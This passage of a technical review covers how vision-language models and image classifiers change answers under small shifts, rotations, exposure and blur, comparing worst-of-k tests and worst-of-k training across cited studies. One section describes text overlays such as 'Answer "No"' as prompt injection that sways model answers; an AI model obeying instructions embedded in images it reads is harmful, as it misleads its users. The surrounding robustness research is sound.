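| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% | 98% |

The last column shows what the earlier equal-fragility formula gives for 27 changes. The measured figure is far lower for every model except GPT-4o, so the flips cluster on some of the images. On images where Qwen2.5-VL-7B flips at least once, it flips under about 5 of the 27 changes on average.

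GPT-4o differs from the open models because of the text overlays, which flipped its answer on 92% of images. Its results for shifts alone look like theirs. A single shift flipped its answer 8% of the time, and at least one of the eight shifts flipped it on 19% of images. If all images were equally fragile, that second figure would be 49%.

Even a tiny shift can change a model's answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but no after a cyclic shift of two pixels. The answer also flipped between yes and no at other small shifts, and the probability of "yes" swung widely instead of staying near one half. The angles at which the older classifiers failed were scattered in much the same way.

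On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of the counting questions, compared with 14% of the questions about the scene as a whole.

### Larger models flip at least as often

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar list of at least 24 changes to images from SEED-Bench. Qwen3-VL-2B's answer flipped on 7.9% of the changed images, and it flipped at least once for 37.6% of the original images. If every change had the same independent 7.9% chance of flipping the answer on every image, the answer would have flipped at least once for at least 86% of them.

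They also compared models of different sizes from three families. The number in each name gives the model's parameters in billions.

| Model | Natural accuracy | Images that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
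| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

In each family, the smallest model is the least accurate and flips on the fewest images. A 32B Qwen model flipped on 54.7% of images, but Wani and colleagues do not rely on this result because the model's accuracy was oddly low under their scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the listed options.

A low flip count can also mean that the model is poor. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scores not far above chance on four-option questions, and a model that ignored the image would never flip its answer.

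### Frontier models and slight changes of exposure

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a worst-of-k test on recent frontier models. The test used questions from M3CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and drew up to 15 random exposure changes per image. Each change was equivalent to about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much light, or to a reduction by the same factor. At least one change altered the model's answer on 9.6% of images for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, were 47.6% and 62.4%.

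Because these draws are random, the bound for surviving images applies. If an answer survives all 15 draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 18% of the exposure changes in this range would flip it.

Written reasoning may make such flips more common. A model that reasons in writing chooses one word or part of a word at a time, and a slightly brighter image can change its choice when two options are almost equally likely. The rest of its reasoning then builds on the changed text. Jung and colleagues compared the two open models' runs on original and altered images. The two likeliest words were less than 30 percentage points apart in probability at 93% of the points where the next word differed, but at only 12% of the other points.

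When Wani and colleagues changed the brightness or contrast of 100 images, at most 1.8% of the answers flipped. Their model wrote no reasoning before its answer. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because their model was also tested on different questions, and their figure is a rate per change, not a worst case over 15 tries.

The two open models were fragile on medical images as well. Rotations of only 1.5 to 4 degrees flipped the answer at least once on 57% of the images for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% for Gemma-3-12B. Changes of exposure flipped answers less often on scenes from robot cameras, on 19% and 26% of the images respectively.

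The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may include random variation, because a hosted model may answer differently on two runs with identical input. Jung and colleagues repeated one full set of 1,040 answers and got exactly the same text, but that check covered only open models. If each answer had a 0.7% chance of changing at random, 15 tries would produce a flip on about 10% of the images, enough to account for the entire GPT-5.5 figure. A tester can measure this variation by sending the unchanged image another 15 times and counting the flips.

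Some evidence suggests that the flips are not pure noise. Of the 41 images that flipped GPT-5.5, 31 also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 20 expected by chance. However, random variation would also be most common on questions that models find hard, so the overlap is not conclusive.

### From flips to errors

Among 27,944 shifted images, Wani and colleagues counted 694 answers that changed from right to wrong and 618 that changed from wrong to right. Roughly 400 more changed from one wrong answer to another. Average accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 points, from 61.7% to 61.4%, even though the answer flipped under at least one shift for 17% of the images.

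Flip counts still put limits on worst-case accuracy. Suppose the unchanged image counts as one of the versions. A model is then right on every version only if it is right on the unchanged image and never flips. With A₀ for natural accuracy and F for the share of images that flip at least once,

$$A_0 - F \;\le\; A_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \min(A_0,\; 1-F)$$

The lower limit applies if the model was initially right on every image that flips, and the upper limit applies if it was initially wrong on as many of them as possible. The ranges for the exposure test are as follows.

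| Model | Natural accuracy | Images that flip | Accuracy on the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 83.6–90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 70.1–78.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 20.7–52.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 0–37.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are 1.4 points apart on the unchanged images and at least 5 points apart on the worst version, though random variation between runs may account for the difference. Jung and colleagues found that the two open models answered only about 30% of flipped images correctly, so most of the flips ended in an error.

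The drop can be calculated more precisely for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that 88% of the answers that stayed the same under every visual change were right, compared with 79% of all answers. They give the share of answers that stayed the same as 64% in one table and 71% in another. The model is therefore right on every version of 56% to 62% of the images, a drop of 16 to 22 points from its natural accuracy. The drop is smaller than the 36% of images whose answers flip because many of those answers were already wrong on the original image.

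The same limits complicate the finding about scale. LLaVA-OneVision-7B flips on more images than the 0.5B model, but it could easily have the better worst-case accuracy. It is right on every version of at least 30% of the images. The smaller model's share may be as low as 13% and can't exceed 33%, its natural accuracy.

Answers that survive the transformations are more often right, so a tester can also use flips to spot likely errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, using only the flips of smaller open models on the same questions. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified 21% at the same precision.

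### Which changes are harmless?

Rosenfeld and colleagues included text overlays that tell the model what to answer, such as *Answer "No"*. Such an overlay is not a harmless change, and including it inflates the totals. On questions whose right answer was yes, *Answer "No"* lowered accuracy from 73% to 52%, while *Answer "Yes"* raised it to 81%.

Wani and colleagues separated the effect of an overlaid instruction from the effect of covering part of the image. An overlay naming an option the model had not chosen changed 19.2% of answers. Random letters in the same place changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%. They therefore treat the overlay as prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the material a model reads.

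Without the overlays, GPT-4o's average flip rate in the test by Rosenfeld and colleagues would fall from 14% to 8%, and the share of its images that flip at least once would fall from 93% to somewhere between 19% and 71%. The published rates for each kind of change don't allow a narrower range.

Rotating a picture can also change the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model pick out the questions that depend on orientation, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to those questions flipped more often, but answers to a considerable number of the others flipped as well.

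Blur and compression avoid this problem because they don't move anything in the picture. In Wani and colleagues' test on 100 images, Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, slightly more than shifts did in their main test. So transformations that alter the right answer don't explain all of the models' instability.

A fixed list of changes is easy to reproduce, but it isn't a random sample. Even if an answer survives all 27 changes, that doesn't statistically limit the share of other changes that would flip it. The shifts are all multiples of 4 pixels, and a model might fail mainly at the distances in between. The total also depends on the length of the list, so the 36% from one study and the 37.6% from the other don't measure the same quantity.

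### Moving the camera slightly

A cyclic shift also differs from camera movement. When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters on the opposite side. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside the crop at every position. The table shows the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

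| Model | One random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | One random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 87.7% |

Shifts of up to 9 pixels along both axes give 361 positions. With DINOv2, 84% of images kept their label at all of them. If every image were equally likely to flip, almost none would have done so, even for this model, so the flips cluster on some of the images here too.

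Training on far more data did not close the gap. Open-CLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, yet it did slightly worse than ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. Part of the difference may come from how Shifman and Weiss assigned labels. They compared each image with labelled examples for open-CLIP, but used a trained classifier for ResNet-50.

The AFC network is immune to cyclic shifts by design, but realistic shifts of up to 9 pixels still changed its label on 12% of the images. A model could therefore pass the cyclic tests used on vision-language models and still fail when a camera moves.

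The 40% in the earlier account of this work is the share of images for which some one-pixel shift changes which of 1,300 pictures of the same class the network ranks as most similar to it. The label itself changes on about 7% of images for DINOv2 and 15% for open-CLIP. In 2018, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* reported that a fixed, imperceptible change fooled the networks then in use 30% of the time. The newer label-change figures are lower, though the tests differ.

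Shifman and Weiss narrow the gap without retraining. Their method scores every possible 140-pixel crop of the image with a fixed rule and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels as before. With DINOv2, the share of images that keep their label under the worst shift of up to 9 pixels rose from 84.2% to 89.5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

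They also prove a minimum for this share, assuming that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, it is

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With n = 224 and k = 140, the minimum is 91% for shifts of 1 pixel but 42% for shifts of up to 9 pixels. The measured shares are higher because the network often gives the same label to a different crop.

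### Neighbouring video frames

Nearby video frames differ slightly, without artificial borders or processing. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after, or about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four people reviewed the frames and removed the roughly one-fifth that had the wrong label or visibly differed from the central frame. The measure, modelled on worst-of-k, counts a video as correct only if the classifier is right on every remaining frame, typically 20.

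The best classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% on the central frames to 70.2% on the worst frames in one collection of videos, and from 92.9% to 84.7% in the other. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5% in the first collection. Models that locate objects showed similar drops. One detector's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, fell from 63.1 to 50.6.

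Other researchers had measured accuracy at a single distance from the central frame, and the best classifiers lost only about 3 points on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The worst-frame test used central frames from the same source, and its best classifier lost 8 points, even though people had already removed the frames that looked different.

Some of the worst-case drop in accuracy is specific to each model. When Shankar and colleagues tested every model on the same frame from each video, the one that fooled the most models, accuracy still fell substantially, but by less than when each model was tested on its own worst frame.

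These classifiers were from 2019. Neighbouring frames also look so alike that testing on twenty of them gives a model fewer separate chances to fail than testing on twenty random transformations would.

### Chains of colour changes

Random draws beat gradient search for rotations and shifts partly because these transformations have only three parameters. Colour changes offer far more combinations. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) built chains of five adjustments to properties such as contrast, brightness and the strength of the red channel. With about 190 adjustments to choose from, more than 200 billion chains are possible.

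They compared independent random draws with an evolutionary search. The search starts with ten random chains of adjustments and measures the model's accuracy under each. It then keeps some chains, favouring those with the lowest accuracy, swaps parts between pairs of them, and replaces each adjustment with a random one 10% of the time. It repeats this for 50 or 100 rounds.

| Task | Natural accuracy | Worst random chain | Worst evolved chain | Chains tried, random / evolved |
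|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% | 1,000 / 3,030 |
| Street scenes, per pixel | 86.2% | 45.8% | 31.1% | 500 / 1,530 |
| Face detection | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% | 15,000 / 6,060 |

The evolutionary search had three times as many tries as random search on the first two tasks, so its lead there is hard to judge. On face detection, it had fewer than half as many tries and still found a chain that was far worse for the model. With so many combinations, learning from earlier tries helps.

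Some of these chains may not be harmless. Volpi and Murino did not check that every chain left the image recognisable, and the face detector tended to fail when a chain hid features such as the nose.

### How averages over corruptions hide the worst case

Volpi and Murino looked for the single chain that lowered accuracy most over a whole set of images: the full test set for CIFAR-10, 30 street scenes, or 1,000 faces at a time. A worst-of-k test instead lets each image have its own worst change. Corruption benchmarks, which apply noise, blur, compression and similar damage to a test set, usually average over the types. If a_ij is 1 when the model is right on image i after change j, and 0 otherwise, then for n images and m changes

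$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j a_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}$$

The worst-of-k score is on the left, accuracy under the single worst change is in the middle, and the benchmark average is on the right. The worst-case figures for colour chains would be the same or lower if the worst chain were chosen separately for each image.

The same average accuracy can come with a large gap or none. Suppose a model is 90% accurate under each of ten corruptions on 100 images, so its average is 90%. If it gets the same ten images wrong every time, it gets the other 90 right under all ten corruptions. If it gets a different ten wrong under each corruption, it gets no image right under all ten. Shankar and colleagues make the same point with two videos that have identical scores on a frame-by-frame measure but very different worst-frame scores.

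The results of Wani and colleagues on 100 images show the same ambiguity. Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, motion blur and noise flipped 8.0%, 7.4%, 4.3% and 2.9% of the answers, an average of less than 6%. If each was applied once per image, the share of images that flipped at least once could be anything from 8% to 23%, depending on how much the sets of flipped images overlap. A benchmark could remove this ambiguity without running the model again by storing the result for each image under each change and reporting the worst case next to the average.

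### Rewording a question

Text models show a similar gap when a user words an ordinary request differently. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, used 100 requests, each with ten rewordings that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. A separate model scored the replies of Llama-2-13b-chat, and the best score for a request could be twice the worst. Some of this spread may come from the scoring, because the best and worst of several noisy scores differ even if the wording has no effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead measured whether answers changed across ten rewordings of each NaturalBench question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 33% of the questions, though a language model wrote the rewordings and some may have altered the meaning. The worst wording is also hard to predict, so a tester still has to try several wordings to find the bad ones. Fu and Barez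 found that replies tended to be worse when the model's internal representation of the worst rewording was farther from that of the original, but the correlation was only 0.36.

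## Does training on the worst of k draws hold up against a fuller search?

Training on the worst of k draws largely holds up against a fuller search. Networks trained on the worst of ten random draws do much better on the full grid than networks trained on single random draws, by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the improvement extends beyond ten-draw tests. However, about three in ten CIFAR-10 images still fail somewhere on the grid after this training, and results are worse for transformation families with more parameters.

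### The training loop

Ordinary training repeats two operations. A forward pass runs the network on an example and gives the loss. A backward pass works out how each of the network's weights should change to lower that loss. Random augmentation applies one random transformation to the example beforehand. Worst-of-k training, as Engstrom and colleagues set it up, chooses the transformation more carefully:

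1. Draw ten settings uniformly from the family for each training image.
2. Run a forward pass on all ten versions.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Run one backward pass on that version and update the weights.

This approximates minimising the worst-case loss defined earlier, but takes the maximum over ten draws instead of the whole family. Each example takes eleven passes instead of two, and Engstrom and colleagues say training takes roughly six times as long. Searching the 775-point grid at every step would take 776 passes per example, which is impractical for training.

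The extra draws matter most for rare failures. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps of 64 images, so each of the 50,000 training images came up about 100 times. If the model fails on 1% of an image's transformations, random augmentation draws a failing one about once in the run. Worst-of-10 training draws at least one on about ten of the 100 occasions, and usually trains on it, because a failing draw tends to have the highest loss.

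### What it gains on the grid

Engstrom and colleagues tested both kinds of training on the 775-point grid.

| Dataset | Natural, random augmentation | Natural, worst-of-10 training | Grid, random augmentation | Grid, worst-of-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 91.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 66.0% | 76.1% | 32.9% | 52.8% |

Yang and colleagues got similar gains with their own networks. Grid accuracy, averaged over five training runs, rose from 58.3% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10, from 28.5% to 38.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 82.6% to 90.4% on house numbers.

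The ImageNet row probably overstates the benefit of worst-of-10 training. The worst-of-10 model has 10 points more natural accuracy than the augmented model, which is odd because its training is harder. As noted earlier, the augmented model may have trained without the usual random crops. The worst-of-10 model seems to have kept them, since it scores 61.2% on the shifts-only grid, close to the standard model's 60.4%. If so, the crops account for part of the 20-point gap.

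The standard ImageNet model is a safer comparison. Its accuracy on unchanged images is within 0.2 points of the worst-of-10 model's, but its grid accuracy is 31.4%, so worst-of-10 training gained 21 points on the grid. Most of the gain was on rotations. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 61.1% on the rotations-only grid but barely changed on shifts alone.

### Wider ranges and voting

Engstrom and colleagues also combined worst-of-10 training with the wider ranges mentioned earlier, which allow rotations of up to 40 degrees. The wider ranges did not reliably improve grid accuracy. They raised the worst-of-10 model's grid accuracy from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet, where natural accuracy also fell by 1.5 points.

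Their other addition works at test time with any trained model. The system makes a few copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image's size, and returns the answer that most copies receive. If the model fails on an image only at scattered combinations of rotation and shift, most copies of a failing version will be classified correctly, so the majority answer will be right.

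| Model | CIFAR-10 grid | CIFAR-10 grid with voting | ImageNet grid | ImageNet grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 58.9% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 69.2% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 71.2% | 81.5% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation with voting does as well as worst-of-10 training without voting. The choice between them depends partly on when extra computation is acceptable, because voting doesn't lengthen training but multiplies the computation needed for every prediction.

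Voting helps only if the model already classifies most rotated copies correctly. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 model's natural accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4% and the standard MNIST model's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. When the test image is already turned by 30 degrees, some of the copies are turned by up to 45 degrees, beyond the test's limit. For the worst-of-10 model on CIFAR-10, voting also raised natural accuracy, from 91.3% to 93.4%.

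### More draws, or a consistency penalty?

Engstrom and colleagues expected better searches to improve training further. The simplest way to search harder is to raise k, and Yang and colleagues tried it together with a consistency penalty, a term that penalises different outputs on an image and its transformed version. In one of their variants, training minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\max_{j\le k}\,D\big(f(T(x;\varphi_j)),\,f(x)\big)$$

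D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula uses the true label only for the unchanged image. The "worst" draw here is the one whose output differs most from the output on the original image, whether or not the model's answer is wrong.

With this penalty, CIFAR-10 grid accuracy was 73.4% for k = 1, 77.3% for k = 10 and 77.5% for k = 20. Going from 10 draws to 20 gained only 0.2 points, about one standard error, and Yang and colleagues report that training took about three times as long. With a different penalty, based on squared differences between outputs, the same increase gained 0.9 points. Ten draws seems a sensible choice for this family.

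The penalty helped more than the extra draws. A single random draw with the penalty gave 73.4%, while ten draws without it gave 71.2% and took far more computation. On house numbers the two were nearly the same, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

Yang and colleagues chose λ by looking at grid accuracy on the test images, so the penalised models' scores are slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small, because a wide range of values for λ beat training without the penalty. Accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images was slightly lower, falling from 92.1% for standard training to 91.8% for worst-of-10 training and 90.8% for ten draws with the penalty. Larger values of λ lowered it further.

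### Why the penalty gets more from each draw

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. They fit a linear function of d inputs to N examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². The augmentation changes the inputs along d_aug independent directions without changing the true answer. The expected excess error is then

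$$\text{with consistency: }\;\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{plain augmentation: }\;\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where d′ is between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentation. In one of their examples, d = 30, N = 50, σ = 1 and the augmentation alters 25 directions. Consistency gives an error of 0.1, while plain augmentation gives something between 0.1 and 0.6.

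The reason is that requiring equal outputs on an example and its altered copies removes the altered directions from the problem. Plain augmentation only adds labelled examples, so the model still has to learn from noisy labels that those directions are irrelevant, and the copies repeat the noise of the originals. This result is about the average error of a linear function under a strict equality requirement, so it makes the CIFAR-10 result less surprising but does not predict its size.

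The gain is sometimes small. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared six penalties, training on images rotated by 0 and 60 degrees and testing on the worst of five angles from 0 to 60. Their preferred penalty, the squared difference, raised worst-angle accuracy from 49.0% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.6% to 95.1% on MNIST. The Kullback–Leibler penalty, which did best for Yang and colleagues, lowered worst-angle accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.6%, though results varied widely between runs. With only two training angles, the models had little opportunity to learn about the angles in between.

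They also measured whether a network produces similar outputs for rotated copies of an image, by checking how many of the image's nearest neighbours in the network's output are its own rotated copies. On MNIST, plain augmentation scored 58% on this measure and a penalty based on cosine similarity scored 29%, although their worst-angle accuracies differed by no more than 0.1 points. So a model can give the right answer at every tested angle even though its outputs vary considerably.

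### A poor attack that trains well

The grid accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show that gradient search for rotations and shifts is less weak in training than in testing. It is a weak test because it stops at minor local peaks.

| Search during training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.3% | 73.4% |
| Worst of ten draws | 71.2% | 77.3% |
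| Five gradient steps | 69.7% | 78.9% |

Gradient search was slightly worse than ten draws without the penalty, but the best of the three with it. It was also the best on CIFAR-100 with the squared-difference penalty, where it gave 52.6% and ten draws gave 49.3%. On house numbers, the two searches were about equal with the penalty.

Part of the explanation is that a search from one starting point gets only one chance to find a failure on an image in a test, while training returns to each image about 100 times, with a new random start each time. The search's five steps can turn the image by at most 1.5 degrees, but over the whole run its starting points cover the range. At each starting point, the search finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the network is trained to flatten the loss in that direction. These small steps made a large difference, since random draws without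 them reached only 58.3%.

It is less clear why the penalty reverses the order. It may matter that the penalty compares every version with the same reference, the output on the original image. Local smoothing would then make the outputs agree across the whole range, whereas ordinary training lets them vary between starting points as long as the label stays correct. This is a guess, and the reversal is based on differences of 1 to 3 points.

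### When does invariance cost no natural accuracy?

Training against pixel-bounded perturbations usually lowers natural accuracy. The drop was 12 points for the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, robustness to rotations and shifts does not conflict with natural accuracy.

Their theorem divides all possible images into separate sets, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture. A model is invariant if it gives the same output on every image in a set.

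- Every image belongs to exactly one set.
- The label doesn't depend on which version in the set one sees.
- The class of models is rich enough to include every invariant function.
- Training minimises the true expected loss, as it could with unlimited data.

Under these conditions, a model that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. Suppose a model's output varies within a set. All versions have the same label distribution, so the model's best output for one version would do at least as well on the others as their current outputs. Using that output for the whole set cannot raise the ordinary loss, and it leaves no version worse than the others. By the second part of the theorem, if every version occurs in the data and the loss satisfies a further technical condition, every model that minimises the ordinary loss must already be invariant.

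The first condition separates this case from pixel noise, where the regions of allowed changes around different images can overlap, so the images do not fall into separate sets. Even for rotations, the condition is an idealisation. If a family allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, two images that differ by a 50-degree rotation can share a version halfway between them, and chains of such overlaps would eventually join an upright 6 to an upside-down one. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only a limited range of versions of each picture occurs in the world.

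House numbers fit the assumptions well, because they already appear at various tilts in photographs and small tilts never change the digit. On these images, worst-of-10 training raised natural accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0%, and ten draws with a penalty gave between 96.0% and 96.5%. CIFAR-10 fits less well, and most of the robust models lost between 0.3 and 4 points of natural accuracy. But when Yang and colleagues trained on the unchanged image and its worst version together, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 93.4%, above the standard model's 92.1%. Grid accuracy was 68.1%, 3 points lower than with the worst version alone. This method also computes the training loss on twice as many images per step, which may account for some of the rise in natural accuracy.

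### A finer grid

Worst-of-10 training draws its transformations at random from continuous ranges, so the model can't learn the grid points specifically. The grid could still be too coarse to find the remaining failures. Yang and colleagues checked this with a grid of 7,500 points instead of 775, in which neighbouring angles were within about 0.8 degrees of each other and neighbouring shifts within 0.7 pixels.

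| Training | Dataset | 775 points | 7,500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | House numbers | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Worst-of-10 | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 68.3% |
| Worst-of-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 48.0% |

On CIFAR-10, searching a grid with nearly ten times as many points lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about 3% of the images that had survived the coarse grid. The coarse grid therefore does not explain the gain of roughly 12 percentage points over random augmentation. A still finer search could lower accuracy below 68.3%. If another tenfold increase in grid points removed another 3% of the surviving images, accuracy would be about 66%. The penalised models lost less accuracy, which suggests that they have fewer narrow patches of failure.

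GeoRobust, the adaptive search described earlier, could serve as a further check. It would probably not lower these figures by much, since it matched a large grid when searching over four parameters on an ordinary ImageNet network. Wang and colleagues ran it on 18 classifiers from a public library, none of them listed as trained on worst-of-k draws. The best, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% accuracy on unchanged images to 65.6% under the search. This is higher than any ImageNet figure in Engstrom and colleagues' work, but the two are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues' test allowed only 20 degrees of rotation and added small changes of size. Larger models tended to do better, so it is unclear how much worst-of-k training would add to a modern network.

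The ten-draw test is a bad way to judge a model trained on the worst of ten draws. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) trained a small MNIST network with this method. It classified 96.8% of digits correctly on the worst of ten new draws but 87.2% on the grid. Its grid accuracy was 10 points below what Engstrom and colleagues got on MNIST with a different network. Barbany Mayor averaged over three training runs, but their results barely differ, so they may amount to a single run.

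### Genetic search in place of random draws

Unlike independent draws, the method in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) builds on the results of earlier draws. Its tool, Sensei, stores a small population of transformations for each training image. On each pass through the training data, Sensei makes new ones by changing a single parameter of an old transformation or by combining parts of two old ones. The network trains on whichever has the highest loss, and the worst few become the population for the next pass. This spreads a search that would be too slow for a single step over the whole of training.

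The Sensei paper compared its method with random augmentation and worst-of-10 training on 15 networks for traffic signs, clothing, everyday objects, faces and house numbers. Like worst-of-10 training, Sensei tried ten transformations per image at each step. The smaller family of transformations had rotation, shift and shear, and the larger one added zoom, brightness and contrast. The test on the larger family left out the two face networks. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every transformation in the test set.

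| Training | Average accuracy, three kinds of change | Average accuracy, six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Random augmentation | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst-of-10 | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Sensei beat worst-of-10 training on every network, by an average of 4.6 points with three kinds of change and 6.6 with six. A guided search has more to find in a larger family of transformations. Training with Sensei took about as long as worst-of-10 training on most datasets. A faster version skips images on which the loss is already tiny for every transformation in the population. It cut training time by about a quarter on average and was still about 3 points more accurate than worst-of-10 training.

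Returns diminish here too. On one CIFAR-10 network, raising the population from 3 to 10 increased accuracy from 61.7% to 67.9% and roughly tripled the training time. Raising it from 10 to 30 added another 2.2 points and nearly tripled the training time again.

The experiments also show that the search has to be repeated as the network changes. Gao and colleagues took finished models, generated as many transformed images as Sensei would have tried, added the worst one for each training image to the training data, and trained for five more passes. On CIFAR-10, this gave 43.7% on the smaller family, compared with 65.8% for worst-of-10 and 70.7% for Sensei. The added images were the worst for the old network, and they stop being the worst once the weights change. Five extra passes may also have been too few.

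Better search and a consistency penalty reduced errors by similar amounts. On a CIFAR-10 network much like the one Yang and colleagues used, Sensei made 23.5% fewer errors than worst-of-10 training, while the penalty had given a reduction of 21.9%. The software and test procedures differed, so the small gap is not good evidence that Sensei works better. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two, since search changes the examples and the penalty changes the loss.

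Other guided searches have done less well. Barbany Mayor kept the worst transformation found so far for each image and tried random changes to it, making them larger after a success and smaller after a failure. With three parameters and ten tries per step, grid accuracy on MNIST was 86.2%, a point below worst-of-10 training. Fifty tries raised it to 90.1% but took about five times the training time. With six parameters, one of three training runs went badly wrong, and the other two still did worse than worst-of-10.

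A search that builds on its earlier results can also get stuck in one place. Barbany Mayor saw his step sizes shrink towards zero and had to reset them. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a similar problem in training networks to recognise objects from different viewpoints, where the search can narrow to a few viewpoints and the network overfits to them. The paper's method learns several clusters of bad viewpoints for each object, with a reward for keeping them spread out, and trains on samples from the clusters. Worst-of-k is simpler and has an advantage here, because independent random draws never narrow in this way.

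### Building the invariance into the network

A designer can also try to build a network that is insensitive to rotations and shifts. Yang and colleagues tested one such network, which uses mirrored copies of its filters and copies rotated by quarter turns. With standard training, its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9%, since a guarantee for quarter turns implies little about 30-degree rotations. Adding random rotations to training raised its accuracy to 71.6%. An ordinary network trained with one random draw and the consistency penalty reached 73.4%.

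They also trained a separate network to estimate how far an image had been rotated and shifted, so that the system could undo the change before classifying. When the system straightened the altered image itself, as it would have to in use, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 44.9%. Another version reached 84.3%, the highest result of all, but it transformed the original image by the true transformation minus the estimate, and neither the original image nor the true transformation would be available in use.

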